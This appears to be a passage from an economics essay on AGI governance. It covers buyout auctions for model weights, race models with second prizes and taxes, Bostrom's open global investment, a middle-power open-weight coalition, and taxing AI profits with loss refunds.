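The AI model in the earlier example adds $100 billion a year in value and would earn its developer $23 billion over its life. Three companies bid $26 billion, $23 billion and $19 billion for the weights and the sole right to use them. With a markup of two, the government offers $46 billion, twice the $23 billion bid. If it publishes the weights nine times out of ten and otherwise sells them for $23 billion, its average cost is $43.7 billion. A developer that had spent $15 billion on the model would make a profit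 of $31 billion instead of $8 billion.

This would be a poor bargain for the public. If the government published the weights, existing users would save about $23 billion, so new uses would have to be worth roughly another $20 billion for the public to break even. People who use a free AI model still have to pay for computing, so at Anthropic's estimated gross margin of 44%, the price could fall by 44% at most. When a drug loses its patent, by contrast, the price can fall by 90%, and many more people can afford it. Open-weight models would also have caught up within months anyway. The government would do better if the higher reward led to models that nobody would otherwise have built.

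The auction also depends on honest bidders. The developer could ask two friendly companies to bid $60 billion each, which would raise the government's offer from $46 billion to $120 billion. In nine cases out of ten, neither company would have to buy anything. The government could discourage this by making random sales more common, but each sale would leave a useful model in private hands. Bidders would also have to examine the weights without copying them, which is much harder than reading a published patent.

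### Whether anyone could buy AGI

An auction held after AGI exists has an advantage over a prize, because nobody has to decide beforehand what AGI is worth. But if an AGI developer were worth $4 trillion, hardly any company could raise enough to bid that much. The government could instead auction 1% of future profits, for which bidders would need about $40 billion, and multiply the resulting price by 100 to estimate the whole value.

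The stock market already does something like this for a listed company, so it might seem simpler to pay double the share price. Investors would see that coming. Let $V$ be the company's value without a buyout, $q$ the chance of a buyout and $m$ the markup. The market price $P$ is then

$$P=q\,m\,P+(1-q)V,\quad\text{so}\quad P=\frac{(1-q)V}{1-qm}.$$

If the government pays twice the price in a buyout, a 25% chance of a buyout raises that price by half, and the price rises without limit as the chance approaches 50%. Kremer's auction avoids this problem because bidders get the invention only when the government doesn't make it free.

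If AGI cost $4 trillion and the developer were paid twice its cost, the price would be $8 trillion, about a year and a half of American federal revenue. A large group of countries could afford that. If they borrowed the money at 4% and repaid it over 20 years, they would pay about $590 billion a year, or half a percent of world output. But each country would be tempted to let the others pay, just as each Blender user could have waited for others to buy the software.

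If the buyers then published the weights, they would also give up the safeguards. They could instead keep the weights secret and offer everyone access at running cost, but that would amount to nationalisation with the owners' consent and would require very good security.

### What a second prize does to a race

A sponsor might hope to calm a race by also rewarding useful systems that fall short of AGI. Economists have studied this idea with a model called an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research but only one can win. If team $i$ spends $x_i$ and its rival spends $x_j$, the team's chance of winning is

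$$\frac{a_i\,x_i}{b_i+x_i+x_j},$$

where $a_i$ is the best chance it could ever have and $b_i$ measures how hard the research is. The prize is worth 1. Each team wants to win above all, but it won't spend so much that it expects to lose money. It is therefore willing to spend until the two teams' total reaches

$$\rho_i=\frac{a_i}{c_i}-b_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the cost of a unit of effort. Only the team with the highest $\rho$ enters, because it spends more than any weaker team could justify.

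Suppose AGI is worth $1 trillion. With everything measured in trillions, let $c$ be 1 and $b$ be 0.1 for both teams, and let $a$ be 0.5 for the leader and 0.4 for the rival. The leader spends $400 billion and has a 40% chance of success. The rival would stop once total spending reached $300 billion, so it stays out.

| Policy | Leader's spending | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| None | $400 billion | 40% |
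| Second prize of $200 billion | $500 billion | 42% |
| 50% tax on the main prize | $150 billion | 30% |
| 80% tax on the main prize | Nothing | 0% |

In the second row, the leader's highest possible chance of winning the second prize instead of the first is also 50%. The second prize makes failure less costly, so the leader spends $100 billion more. This speeds up the race but hardly changes the chance of AGI in this example. A sponsor could still use the second prize to encourage safety by paying only for systems that pass strict tests. A government could do the same by taxing safer systems less, but both approaches require someone to measure safety reliably.

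If the leader cared more about profit than about winning, it would spend only $80 billion, and the rival would enter and spend $220 billion. More teams would compete, but they would spend less in total, and the chance that either builds AGI would fall to 32%.

### Selling shares to the world

Bostrom's open global investment would spread the developer's profit among more owners without limiting it. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a version with one American company, but also allows for several companies. Foreign governments and their citizens could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Some shares would carry extra votes, and the company could reserve those for citizens of countries that accepted common rules on AI.

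The American government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. This promise is hard to believe when trillions of dollars are at stake, so Bostrom suggests ways to deter the government from breaking it. The company could keep some of its data centres and weights abroad. Several countries could each hold a digital key, and the American data centres would shut down unless enough of those countries regularly sent a signal. Rich and powerful Americans who owned shares would also have a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

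These measures protect the investors better than they protect the weights. Every foreign data centre with a copy gives thieves another target, and a host country could seize what is on its soil. Rich shareholders might also lobby against safety rules that would lower their dividends. Bostrom would leave the government free to make such rules and expects it to work very closely with the company.

He argues that this would be fairer than an American government project, which would leave out 95.8% of the world's people. He measures both on the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything. He estimates that ownership of an American project would score 0.96, even if all Americans shared it equally, compared with 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide ownership of shares.

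The comparison makes open investment look better for most people than it would be. If AGI made $1 trillion a year, an American project could pay every American about $2,900 a year. With open investment, the richest 1% of the world would probably get half or more of the money. The poorest half of the world would get almost nothing either way. Bostrom replies that governments, pension funds and charities could buy shares on behalf of people who can't afford them, and that many countries would tax their own shareholders' gains.

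An international project could share the benefits more evenly. One model is CERN, the European physics laboratory that many governments fund together. Bostrom thinks a CERN for AGI would be slow to set up and hard to keep secure with staff from around the world. Another model is Intelsat, a satellite organisation in which member countries invested money and held votes roughly in proportion to their investment. It earned a return, but the Soviet Union set up a competing system. Neither model would stop a country from racing to build AGI on its own.

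Bostrom expects open investment to reduce that temptation a little. A country with shares in the leading company gains something if that company wins, but it might still build its own AGI for fear of losing access to the company's. Under the June 2026 export order, for example, foreign customers lost the use of Anthropic's best models even though foreign investors kept their stakes.

Bostrom wrote in 2025 that the world was already fairly close to his proposal, and Anthropic's share sale has since brought it closer. But Anthropic's ordinary shares carry very little control, and nobody can buy OpenAI's on a stock exchange yet. Revell (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* that Altman wants to deal with safety first.

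### A shared model one step behind

Countries that don't expect to build AGI first could pay for a weaker system and give it away. Garicano and Saa-Requejo want a coalition of middle powers, including European countries, to fund an open-weight model one or two tiers behind the best. Its main purpose would be to stop the leading developers from raising their prices or cutting off countries' access.

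They think this is affordable because China's private investment in AI in 2025 was only $12.4 billion, compared with $286 billion in the United States. In early 2026, Z.ai was spending about $630 million a year on research. A coalition could spend ten times as much as Z.ai for about $6 billion a year. If its countries spent $100 billion a year on AI, the model would pay for itself by keeping prices 6% lower than otherwise.

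One reader of their essay objected that if competition is about to make models cheap, Europe shouldn't spend money on competing and should instead support companies that build products on other people's models. Garicano and Saa-Requejo see the shared model as insurance in case competition fails, and they would keep it even if it never led to a commercial success. Free Chinese models already provide some of that insurance, but the coalition couldn't be sure that China would keep publishing them.

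This plan is unusually easy to enforce because nobody can take back weights that people have downloaded. It would do little to repay the first developer of AGI and would probably reduce its profits. The leading companies might then race less because winning was worth less, or race harder to stay ahead of the free model. But the coalition also couldn't take back a dangerous model. Under an earlier plan for a European "CERN for AI", the project would have stopped publishing weights as its models became more capable, but Garicano and Saa-Requejo want to keep the weights open by default.

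### Taxing the profits

A tax on AI profits could pay people whose wages fall, but it may raise too little when they first need help. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy with three groups of workers. AI can replace the first group, such as routine coders. The second group, such as engineers, helps to build AI, and their pay rises faster than the economy grows. The third group, such as nurses, neither builds AI nor can be replaced by it, and their pay grows in line with the economy.

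When one company controls AI, its profit at first grows more slowly than the losses of the workers it competes with. Suppose, for example, that a million office workers earn $50,000 a year each, and an AI that can do one worker's job costs $46,000 a year to run. The company charges $48,000 and sells enough AI to do the work of 50,000 people, making a profit of $100 million. But every worker now has to accept $48,000 to compete with the AI, so together they lose $2 billion. Even a 100% tax on the company's profit would cover only a twentieth of their loss.

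Later the AI does the work of two million people, and each person's worth of work costs $5,000 to run and sells for $30,000. The company makes $50 billion, while the million workers lose $20 billion. A 40% tax on the profit would now be enough to cover their loss.

Until then, Jackson and Kanik would also tax the workers who help to build AI. If the government only wants to keep the first group as well off as before, this extra tax can eventually fall. If it wants everyone to gain equally, taxes have to keep rising as AI improves. Among other things, the model leaves out the possibility that AGI replaces the engineers and nurses too. In that case there would be fewer well-paid workers to tax, and profits would matter more.

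A government could also cap the company's price at the competitive level, which would leave less profit to tax but more output to share. But that price may not cover the cost of inventing the AI, a cost that Jackson and Kanik's model leaves out.

Investors' main objection to a high tax on profits is that they lose everything when a developer fails but keep only part of the gain when it succeeds. Norway addresses this problem in its oil industry by taxing companies' profits at 78% and refunding most of the tax value of their losses, so the state shares in their losses as well as their profits.

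Suppose a government taxed AI profits at 50% and refunded half of any loss. If a developer spent $60 billion on AGI and failed, it would lose $30 billion. If it earned $200 billion, it would keep $100 billion after putting in $30 billion of its own money, the same rate of return as without the tax. In the race model, such a tax halves both the prize and the cost of effort, so the leader spends as much in total as it would without the tax. The tax limits the developer's share without discouraging the developer, but it also doesn't slow the race.

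The government would have owed Anthropic and OpenAI about $7 billion in refunds for the third quarter of 2026, when they together lost about $14 billion. It would also have to stop companies from passing off other expenses as research. Unlike an oil field in Norway, a developer could move, training its next model in a country with lower taxes. The United States could still tax a company that stayed American, and its control over exports of advanced chips would make leaving difficult. A smaller country would have much less leverage.
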